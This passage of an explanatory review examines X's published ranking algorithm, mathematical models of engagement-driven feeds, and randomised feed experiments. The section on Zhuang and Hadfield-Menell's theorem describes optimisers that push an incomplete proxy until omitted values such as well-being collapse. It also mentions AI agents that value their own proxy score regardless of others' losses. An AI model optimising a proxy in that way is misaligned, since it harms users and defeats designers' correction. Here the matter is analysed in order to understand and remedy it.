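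X filled some of these gaps in August 2026, when it added the weights and training code for Phoenix, along with synthetic data for experiments. *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, by Kumari, reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so as not to help spammers evade them. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory, also lists as missing the live model's trained parameters, the prompts for the content classifiers, and several severity thresholds that X had overwritten with 9.99. The inventory is weak evidence because it is unsigned, but the absence of the trained parameters is consistent with Narayanan's 2023 statement that platforms generally cannot release trained models because doing so would violate users' privacy.

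Without the live model, an outsider can apply the formula only to invented probabilities, as in the example of the steam engine and the cyclists. The weights set how much a 3 percent chance of a reply adds to the score, but the trained model determines whether the probability for a given user and post is 3 percent or 0.3 percent. A tenfold difference in that probability matters more than most changes to the weights. Narayanan said that data matter much more than code, and that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget, in discussing the January release, that if the training data are biased, the model may be biased whatever rules surround it.

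Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, argues that a preference for right-wing extremist content has moved from the source code into the trained model, because such content attracts strong reactions and the model learned to predict reactions. This mechanism is plausible, but the published code is equally compatible with a model that has no such preference, so support for the claim has to come from what X actually shows people.

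It is also unclear whether X runs the code it publishes. Musk said in July 2026 that X would invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Before the August release, X gave some external researchers early access, and it says that they trained and ran the Phoenix scorer themselves, as ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports. A successful run is good evidence that the code works, but not that X used the same code and settings to produce users' feeds. The EU's Digital Services Act may eventually help outsiders check this, since it gives approved researchers a right to non-public data from the largest platforms. Bekavac and Mayer think that this right could extend to source code, though the law does not mention it.

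Even a complete and verified copy of the system would leave out its users. Narayanan points to the feedback between users and the ranker, which takes experiments to understand. Part of this feedback was visible within days of the August release, when Social Media Today told brands that the best way to reach more people on X was now to make posts that others would share by copying the link. If enough brands follow that advice, the feed will fill with posts designed to get their links copied, and a copied link will no longer mean what it did when X gave it a weight of 20.

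## What mathematical models show

X's published weights show what its formula rewards, but not whether ranking a feed that way leaves users better or worse off. Several groups of researchers have built mathematical models to work out when such a feed helps or harms users. The results follow mathematically from each model's assumptions, so how well they apply to a real platform depends on how well those assumptions fit it.

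### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The host can't tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or hopes somebody will take them away. A platform that takes long sessions as a sign of satisfaction has the same problem. The model assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so none of the results depend on the profit motive.

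The model splits the user into an impulsive self, who reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, who looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Three numbers describe the content:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another one.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, who then goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

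Each item also costs the user *W*, the value of whatever else she could have been doing.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested and gains *v* − *W* per item on average, for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of them costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Together:

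expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Raising *p* lengthens the session and lowers the user's utility. She foresees this and doesn't open the app if her expected utility is below zero. The table uses invented values of *v* = 1.5, *q* = 0.8 and *W* = 1.

| *p* | Expected session length (items) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
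| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that raised *p* step by step and watched only session length would see sessions lengthen steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only *p*, the value that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility, so she is only just willing to visit.

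More moreish content isn't always worse, because people often enjoy the content that hooks them. Suppose that in the example *v* rises by 0.8 times *p*. Utility then grows from 2.5 at *p* = 0 to 3.5 at *p* = 0.5, while the session grows from 5 items to 6. Beyond that point utility falls but sessions keep getting longer, up to nearly 11 items at *p* ≈ 0.86, where utility reaches zero. Longer sessions therefore indicate higher utility only up to *p* = 0.5, and the platform can't tell from session length which side of that point it is on.

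Engagement and utility can also diverge when users don't act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must have either a higher *p* than the best feed, or a higher *q* and a lower *v*. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With *p* at zero, raising *q* to 0.9 and cutting *v* to 1.1 lengthens the session from 5 items to 10 and lowers utility from 2.5 to 1.

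The paper also gives conditions under which maximising engagement does little harm. If no available content has a *p* above some small number α, and the value of all content lies within β of a common value *v*₀, the user loses at most

2β × (session length under the best feed) + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.02, *v*₀ = 1.5 and a best session of 5 items, the loss is at most 0.28, while the best feed gives a utility of about 2.5. An archive of lectures that are similar in quality might come close to these conditions. A large social network probably doesn't, since its posts differ greatly in value.

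A platform could look for signs of which case it is in. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors suggest a high *p*. So does a survey in which people report less satisfaction after very long sessions, because in the model satisfaction eventually falls with session length if *p* is greater than *q* and eventually rises if *q* is greater. A platform could also test this with break reminders, which give the reflective self a chance to leave. If many users leave when reminded, the content was probably keeping them there against their wishes. Surveys yield far less data than clicks, but a platform needs less data to find out what kind of content it has than to rank every post.

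The model leaves out habit. Its users never change, and every item in a session comes from the same mix. It also assumes users predict their own behaviour correctly. If they underestimated *p*, they would keep visiting even when visiting made them worse off, and zero would no longer be the worst outcome. Finally, it counts only the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. That is a judgement about welfare, and someone who thinks impulsive enjoyment has some value would estimate smaller losses.

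### A proxy that leaves something out

The theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes no assumptions about psychology and concerns any score that omits something people care about. One of the paper's examples is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, but the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy score, because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. To represent the limits on users' attention and screen space, the model requires the squares of the four quantities to add up to no more than 100.

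The starting values and the path in this table are invented.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy, which includes only revenue and engagement quality, rises throughout. Utility also rises at first, because these two quantities increase a lot while diversity and well-being fall only a little. Past the midpoint, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh any further gains, and utility falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell repeated the exercise with every pair of the four quantities as the proxy, and utility ended up below its starting level each time.

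This happens in general because lowering an omitted quantity that is above its minimum frees resources for a rewarded one, so a thorough optimiser will lower it. If the process settles, every omitted quantity ends at its minimum, which may be tolerable. But by the main theorem, complete optimisation of any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be closed and bounded.) Second, at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the omitted quantities stop at zero, so the damage is limited.

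Diminishing returns are the typical case in which the first condition holds, because the more there is of something, the less utility comes from spending more resources on it. The condition fails if the rate at which one thing can be traded for another never worsens. For example, if utility were revenue plus well-being, and the two could add up to at most 10, a system could trade one for the other forever and utility would stay at 10.

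The theorem also assumes that lowering any quantity always frees resources, so it does not cover cases where an omitted quantity supports a rewarded one. For example, if a community becomes so unpleasant that people leave, advertising revenue falls, so a system that maximised revenue would have some reason to protect well-being. The theorem does not specify how soon the decline begins, so a real platform could be at the start of the table, where more optimisation still helps. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), a model of AI agents inside firms, cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell as background for a narrower assumption, that an agent may value its own proxy score without regard to others' losses.

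Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work under added assumptions. One is to hold the omitted quantities constant, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard, because the system would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. This fails if the system would destroy any amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, since the only safe course then is to switch it off at once. If the system reduces omitted quantities only when it gains something in return, designers can reward whatever currently yields the most utility per unit of resources, let the system run for a short time, and choose again. Utility improves as long as they check often enough relative to how fast the system changes things. In the table, revenue and engagement quality were the right proxy at the start, but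 the designers should not have kept it past the midpoint. The two remedies can be combined by holding all but two quantities fixed and choosing a new pair at each check, which leads to the best possible state.

Designers who revise the proxy must be able to see every quantity at each check, including the well-being they left out because they couldn't measure it. By this theorem, revisions such as X's cut in the weight of a reply can reliably help only if somebody also tracks what the formula omits.

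### Rankings that a dot product cannot produce

Even with a perfect objective, the number of dimensions in a recommender's embeddings can limit which rankings it produces. If each user and each item has only one number, the score is their product. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) points out that this allows only two rankings. Users with a positive number all get the items in one order, and users with a negative number get the reverse.

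If each user and item has an embedding of two numbers, the embeddings are points on a plane. For any pair of items, a line through the origin separates the users who get the first item ranked higher from those who get the second ranked higher. The line is at right angles to the difference between the two items' embeddings. Four items make six pairs, so six lines cut the plane into at most 12 sectors, and everyone in a sector gets the same order. Four items have 24 possible orders, so no user can get at least half of them. Ten items allow at most 90 orders out of more than 3.6 million. Ohsaka and Togashi prove that *n* items in *d* dimensions allow at most *n*²ᵈ orders.

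This bound rises so fast with *d* that the number of rankings is unlikely to be a problem in itself. With 64 dimensions and 20,000 films, well-placed embeddings allow far more rankings than there are people. Working out which rankings are missing is harder and requires more than the bound.

A second theorem gives part of the answer. Suppose a user's embedding scores two popular films above an obscure one. A third film whose embedding lies halfway between the popular two gets the average of their scores, so it also ranks above the obscure film, whether or not the user would prefer it. Ohsaka and Togashi show that the same holds for any item in a cone-shaped region around the popular ones, and that this region grows as the comparison includes more items of either kind.

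Researchers trained matrix factorisation models with embeddings of different lengths on public data about films, songs and product reviews. The models with short embeddings recommended more of the popular items. Some models were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in how much of the catalogue they recommended, so an engineer who compared only accuracy could unknowingly choose a model that recommended less of it.

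The researchers then simulated repeated retraining. They trained a model on half of each user's records, let it recommend 50 items, added the successful recommendations to the data, and trained it again. On the film data, models with 128- and 256-dimensional embeddings did worse than one with 64 dimensions in the first round but not in later rounds. The usual academic test covers only the first round and would have favoured the shortest embeddings. Because the simulation took people's tastes from old records, it can't show how they would have reacted to films they had never come across.

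Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied the step before ranking, in which a system finds candidates. They asked how many dimensions embeddings need so that, for every possible set of *k* documents out of *n*, some query scores those documents above all the others by a given margin. Each set needs its own query, the queries must lie at least a certain distance apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit into a given number of dimensions. For a margin of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a million documents, sets of 10 need at least 52 dimensions, sets of 100 at least 425, and sets of 1,000 at least 3,296. Most web-scale search systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

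These minimums are probably far too low for real systems, which have to learn their embeddings from data. But the bound requires a system to be able to retrieve every set of 100 videos out of a million without mistakes. No recommender has to do this, because nobody would want most of those sets.

Weller and colleagues also built a simple test with 50,000 made-up profiles of people and 1,000 questions, such as "Who likes apples?", each with two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20 percent of the right answers in their top 100. They also failed on a version with only 46 profiles. Something about how the models learn, and not only geometry, must be at fault, because 12 dimensions are enough for 46 profiles if a computer may place the points freely, and the models had 1,024 or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read the 46 profiles and all the questions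 together, answered every question correctly. So the limit applies to systems that compare one embedding with another, and not to the heavier rankers that examine user and item together, although those rankers can only sort what the retrieval step has found.

### Minority tastes and deliberate over-rating

In a simple example with 100 readers, 90 rate a popular novel 1 and a niche novel 0, and the other 10 do the opposite. The table of ratings contains two patterns. A pattern's strength, called its singular value, is here the square root of the number of readers who share it, so the strengths are about 9.5 and 3.2. A system with limited capacity or limited data learns only the stronger patterns. If it learns only patterns with a strength above 4, it learns what the 90 like and predicts nothing useful for the 10. By the usual measure, total squared error, this is the right choice, since dropping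 the minority's pattern adds 10 to the error, compared with 90 for the majority's.

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove more generally that a platform recommends popular items to everyone when a minority's tastes are very different from the majority's and the platform has explored too few ratings. They then analyse a remedy that some users already practise. On TikTok, for example, readers have organised to interact more with books by marginalised authors. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had at some time interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

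Suppose thirty of the ninety mainstream readers in the example agree to rate the niche novel 0.8, although they have no interest in it. This raises the strength of the second pattern to about 4.6, above the cut-off, so the system learns both patterns and recommends the niche novel to the ten who want it. The thirty still get the popular novel, because they rated it 1. If they had rated the niche novel 1.2, the system would have recommended it to them as well. Under the paper's conditions, too, the false ratings must be high enough for the system to learn the minority's tastes, but not so high that it treats the helpers as members of the minority.

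When the helpers lie about their tastes, the recommendations get better. This benefits a platform that wants accurate recommendations. It also benefits one that wants as much engagement as possible, because the helpers interact more than they otherwise would. Users who mean to protest against a platform may therefore be increasing its revenue.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They altered the records of 80 percent of the readers who mostly liked the 30 most popular books, so that each appeared to have read one of ten niche books and other books by niche authors. They then trained a recommender based on a language model on the altered records. Recommendations for niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the researchers only simulated coordination by editing the data. A real campaign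 would have to recruit a very large share of mainstream readers and tell them how much to exaggerate. People who want to promote spam could also use the same method.

### Options that no weights select

If a platform ranks items by a weighted sum of engagement and welfare, an item that does moderately well on both may never come first, whichever non-negative weights the platform chooses. Suppose three items have engagement and welfare values of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If engagement has a weight of *w* and welfare has a weight of 1 − *w*, the items score 10*w*, 4 and 10(1 − *w*). Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme items always scores at least 5 and beats the balanced item. The balanced item comes last whenever *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is when the two weights are close to equal.

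Neither of the other items beats (4, 4) on both values, so somebody could reasonably prefer it, but changing the weights will never bring it to the top. Multiplying the two values does, because (4, 4) then scores 16 and the other two items score 0. Instagram and YouTube have used formulas that multiply values, and these can favour balanced items in the same way, because multiplying heavily penalises values near zero. (4, 4) also comes first if the platform removes items with a welfare value below 3 and sorts the rest by engagement.

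The weighted sum is right to pass over the balanced item if benefits simply add up over an evening. A feed that shows both extreme items then averages (5, 5), which is better on both counts than two items at (4, 4). But the weighted sum is wrong if an item with no welfare value does harm that the next item can't repair. In either case, the platform needs a number for welfare, which X's published formula doesn't include.

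### Creators who respond to the score

Ranking by a score also affects what people make. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models two or more creators who each produce one item and compete to have the platform recommend it. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality and how much to use tricks such as clickbait. Quality and tricks both raise engagement, but tricks raise it more for the same money. Users like quality and dislike tricks, some more than others, and they refuse any item that would leave them worse off than doing something else. The platform recommends the item with the highest engagement among those the user would accept.

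The following numbers are invented but fit the model's assumptions. All users are alike, an item's utility to them is 1 + quality − tricks, and its engagement is quality + tricks. Each unit of quality takes 0.2 units of effort, and each unit of tricks takes 0.01. An item made with no effort has a utility of 1. A creator who wants more engagement starts with tricks because they take less effort, but at one unit of tricks, utility falls to zero and any more would drive users away. After that, each additional unit of tricks requires another unit of quality. With 0.64 units of effort, a creator can produce 3 units of quality and 4 of tricks, for an engagement of 7.

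In this model, ranking by engagement rewards quality because creators need quality to make their tricks tolerable. Better items therefore tend to contain more tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for the general model and find the same correlation in a set of Twitter posts.

But the user in the example gains nothing from the extra quality, because the tricks cancel out its benefit and her utility is zero. If the platform chose at random among acceptable items, creators would gain nothing by making an effort, and she would get an item made without effort, with a utility of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement can be worse for users than random recommendation. Once creators have adapted to the ranking, it can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Both results show only that these outcomes are possible, and a platform that wanted to rank by quality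 would first need a way to measure it.

Raising the cost of tricks can lower the average quality of what people consume. If tricks in the example cost 0.1 per unit, the same 0.64 buys only 1.8 units of quality and 2.8 of tricks. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that being more open about the ranking formula, which presumably makes it easier to game, may therefore raise quality. If so, X's publication of its weights could lead to better posts. It would not necessarily make readers happier, because utility in the example is zero at either cost.

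The result that engagement rewards quality depends on the assumption that users can recognise and refuse a bad item before they consume it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Clickbait works largely because people can't judge an article from its headline. The users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, who keep watching after they want to stop, don't fit the assumption either. If many real users are like them, creators don't need as much quality to keep an audience, so ranking by engagement gives them less reason to provide it.

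## What randomised experiments on feeds show

The mathematical models rest on assumptions about how people behave. In a randomised experiment, researchers can change people's feeds and observe what they do. They assign people to different feeds by chance, so with enough people the groups are alike on average in everything except the feed. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the likely cause.

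### X's algorithm, switched on and switched off

In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed, "Following", and an algorithmic one, "For you", which was the default. In "For you", X's ranker reordered the posts from followed accounts, left some out, and added posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation. Through the polling firm YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid $2.50 to those who stayed on it and answered a second survey. The average participant spent seven weeks in the study, and 4,965 people completed it. The ranker was probably the one whose weights Twitter had published that spring, or something close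 to it, not the transformer X introduced in 2026.

Before the study, 1,206 of these people had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off, each time comparing users who changed feeds with users who kept the one they had. About 85 percent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The results below compare everyone by assigned feed, including those who did not keep to it, so they slightly understate the effect of using a feed.

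The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile of a group to about the 55th. Effects in bold are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | **+0.08** | 0.00 |
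| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | **+0.12** | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The algorithmic feed was more engaging. Of the people who switched to it, 82 percent said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. These figures come from self-reports, not usage logs.

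Political views also changed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25 percent of those who switched the algorithm on called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who didn't switch. Those who switched were also more likely to lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (41 percent compared with 33 percent), and gave higher priority to inflation, immigration and crime, the issues that Republicans consider important. For the questions on Trump and on priorities, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 45 experiments, which is only moderately strong evidence. The combined index is more convincing because it doesn't depend on selecting the questions where answers happened to change, and chance would produce its result about once in 250 experiments.

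*Affective polarisation* is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. It didn't change in either experiment, and neither did the party people identified with. Views on particular issues in the news seem easier to shift in seven weeks than party loyalties. Most of the shift came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. However, Gauthier and colleagues say their sample is too small to compare these groups reliably.

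### What the algorithm put in the feed

Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each tab. This produced about 268,000 posts from each kind of feed. A language model then labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account, and human annotators checked a sample of the labels.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
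|---|---|---|
| Political content | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts by news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological feed. The ranker itself causes some of this gap, since the posts it promotes reach more people who might like them.

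Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, but liberal posts still outnumbered them by nearly two to one, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The largest political change was that established news outlets, both liberal and conservative, lost more than half their share of the feed, while activists on both sides gained. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people's views moved because they saw more conservative activists or because they saw less ordinary reporting.

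### Why switching it off did not undo the effect

Turning the algorithm off moved the combined index by 0.02 in the conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. If turning it off had the equal and opposite effect to turning it on, the index would have moved by 0.12 in the liberal direction. A small sample doesn't explain the difference, because three times as many people took part in this half of the study as in the other.

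Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They collected the public follow lists of 2,387 participants. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched the algorithm on were following at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who didn't switch. The additional follows went mainly to conservative activists. Follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed, presumably because few people unfollow accounts when they change feeds.

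Accounts that people follow while using the algorithm also appear in their chronological feed, so returning to the "Following" tab would not restore their old feed. The researchers found that after seven weeks with the algorithm, people would have seen a larger share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched to the algorithm. The difference was 9 percentage points, an increase of 60 percent.

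This explanation fits the data, but nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, which would have tested it directly. The evidence on feeds at the end of the study also comes from only 599 people. Another explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were different to begin with. They were slightly older and better educated, and they used X more often. The results held after adjusting for those differences, but a survey can't measure every difference. For example, someone who dislikes being steered might both avoid the algorithm and react to it unusually.

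### The earlier result from Facebook and Instagram

Guess and colleagues worked with Meta on a similar comparison, published in *Science* in 2023 as *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* Some participants kept the usual algorithmic feed, and the researchers moved the others to a chronological one. The study ran from October to December 2020 and covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public-affairs school at Guess's university.

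Participants with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Guess put the reduction at 20 percent on Facebook and 11 percent on Instagram. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* gives 73 percent, which doesn't fit his numbers. It also reports that participants moved to other platforms, so their total time on social media must have fallen less than their time on Facebook or Instagram did.

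On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less uncivil content and more content from moderate sources, but it also contained 15 percent more political content and 69 percent more content from untrustworthy sources. The increase in untrustworthy content was small in absolute terms, because such sources made up only about 3 percent of what people saw under the usual ranking, according to figures compiled in an independent analysis by Cunningham (2023). Facebook's ranker had evidently been limiting some of this content. A ranker that relies mostly on engagement can still include rules or predictions that protect users, and switching to a chronological feed removes those too.

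None of this measurably changed participants' political attitudes. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that their views were no more or less polarised than other users'. One companion experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, and another showed people less from sources that shared their politics. In all three experiments, the effect on affective polarisation was below 0.03 standard deviations, and Cunningham notes that the margin of error was about as large. The one clear effect off the platform was that people who saw no reshared posts knew slightly less about the news.

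### Reconciling the two results

The two studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Neither found an effect on affective polarisation. Participants in the Meta study were used to an algorithmic feed, so the study corresponds to the half of the X experiment in which people switched the algorithm off. That half also found no change in attitudes. If Facebook's ranker had influenced which pages people followed and which groups they joined over the years, they would still have been following those pages and belonged to those groups after three months of chronological order.

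That would explain the lack of an effect on Facebook, but it doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had ever changed anyone's politics. To test whether it had, researchers would have to switch ranking on for people who had never had it, and by 2020 few such people were left on Facebook.

Gauthier and colleagues look for support in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. They cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarisation. Cunningham reads the study as weaker support than it seems. The study's polarisation index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and people who leave Facebook will naturally see less of that news. Without that question, the effect is half as large and no longer statistically significant. The study's two measures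 of affective polarisation showed no significant change.

The platforms also differed in how much political content they showed. Under the usual ranking, it made up about 14 percent of what users in the Meta study saw on Facebook and 5 percent on Instagram. Among the X users whose feeds Gauthier and colleagues recorded, it was about half. Researchers on the two projects classified posts differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Facebook had also sharply reduced partisan content before its experiment began. Reordering a feed that contains little politics is unlikely to change many political opinions.

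X's algorithm also raised the conservative share of political posts for both groups, from 5.4 to 9.3 percent for Democrats and from 52.4 to 54.2 percent for Republicans and independents. An algorithm that gave each side more of its own material might change the distance between the parties without moving the average, and researchers would need different questions to detect that change. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their result comes from one platform at one time and may depend on the platform owner's preferences. The evidence so far doesn't show how much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from the direction of the switch and how much from the platforms.

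### Removing toxic posts

Switching between whole feeds changes thousands of posts at once. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower experiment that left the platforms' rankers alone. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments, meaning rude, disrespectful or hostile ones, on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. All 742 participants (ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025) installed the extension, but it hid toxic content only for a randomly chosen group. In a 2023 draft, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues put the toxic share of what people were shown at 6.6 percent.

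People who saw less toxicity spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Their own posts and comments were also less toxic. The comparison group had no posts hidden, so some of the drop in use could be because people had less to read. Hiding the same number of ordinary posts from another group would separate the effect of seeing fewer posts from the effect of seeing less toxicity. In a separate survey experiment, however, the researchers found that toxicity arouses curiosity, which suggests that people pay particular attention to it.

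If toxic posts hold people's attention, a ranker trained to predict engagement will tend to favour them, and a company that removes them gives up some advertising revenue. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of an incomplete proxy. The change in what participants wrote suggests that seeing toxic posts also leads people to write more of them. A ranker that scores each post by one reader's likely reactions leaves out what that reader later writes to other people.

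### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

In April and May 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign of short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers, in a friendly way, that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed the results for 200,000 users, half of whom the platform had randomly assigned to receive the campaign.

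The platform changed its ranking formula in one respect. For users in the campaign group, between one and five in the morning,

score of a reminder clip = usual score + *b*

where *b* is a constant that the platform kept secret. The addition made a clip more likely to appear without forcing it into the feed, and it stopped once a user had received one clip. During the campaign week, 18.5 percent of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the comparison group. Since an average user gets about 400 videos a day, the platform had altered a tiny part of anyone's feed.

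Use between one and five in the morning rose by 14.75 percent across the campaign group, and total use rose by 2.18 percent. People who never opened the app at night showed no change, which suggests the experiment worked as designed. After the campaign ended, total use stayed 0.8 to 1 percent higher for six weeks, and night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues also estimate that night use rose by 93 percent among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign. The proportional rise for this group was probably smaller, because the percentage is the increase divided by an average that includes the third of the sample who never used the app at night. People in the group must have been awake and using the app to see a reminder, so they probably started from a higher level.

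According to the researchers, the ranker had underestimated how much some users would enjoy celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The reminder clip produced a reaction that the ranker could learn from, and the platform went on recommending related videos after the extra points had gone.

The feeds changed slightly after the campaign. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations that were games rose by 3.9 percent, from 3.92 to about 4.07 percent of the total. Relative to their earlier shares, anime rose by 2.5 percent and sports by 1.3 percent, while books fell by 2.4 percent and current affairs by 1.3 percent. Categories that celebrity fans had watched before the campaign tended to gain the most, as the explanation predicts.

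But celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6 percent, much less than games, which is odd if the ranker had mainly learned that users like celebrities. People may watch more games and anime late at night, in which case any increase in night use would shift the mix. Habit could also explain part of the persistence, since someone who stays up late for a week may keep doing so. Luo and colleagues argue against several explanations based on users alone, including novelty and persuasion, and the lasting change in recommendations suggests that the ranker learned something. Their data don't show how much of the extra viewing came from the ranker and how much from the users.

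They describe the result as a better match between users and videos. By the platform's measure it was, since people watched a larger share of what they were offered. But the campaign was meant to get these people to stop watching. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions don't by themselves show that users are better off. A ranker that learns from watching will use every reaction to a bedtime reminder to choose what to show next.

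### How posters respond to getting more likes

Rankers also influence people who write posts, because they determine how many readers a post gets. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. Twitter chose a third of them at random and multiplied the ranking scores of their tweets by 16 for two weeks. Everyone in the study tweeted at least once in those two weeks. None of them knew about the boost, and they saw only the likes, retweets and replies they received.

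Boosted users received 724 of these on average, against 269 for the others, but the median was 8 in both groups. Multiplying a score by 16 does little for someone with few followers, so most of the additional attention went to a small number of accounts with many followers.

In the two weeks after the boost ended, boosted users spent six minutes more on Twitter than the others, an increase of 1 percent. That is less than a second for each of the 456 additional reactions. This average mostly reflects people who received thousands of reactions and probably barely noticed one more. Using a statistical model that allows for such differences, the researchers estimate that an additional like, retweet or reply leads the average user to spend 8.4 seconds more on the platform. For the most responsive 1 percent, the average is about 2.4 minutes. These tend to be people with older accounts and more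 followers who no longer visit every day. Boosted users also posted slightly more and gave others slightly more likes.

Mummalaneni and colleagues suggest that a platform could use these estimates in its ranking. If *s* is the predicted chance that a reader engages with a post, and θ is the number of minutes by which one more reaction would increase the poster's own use, the new score would be

score = *s* × (1 + λθ)

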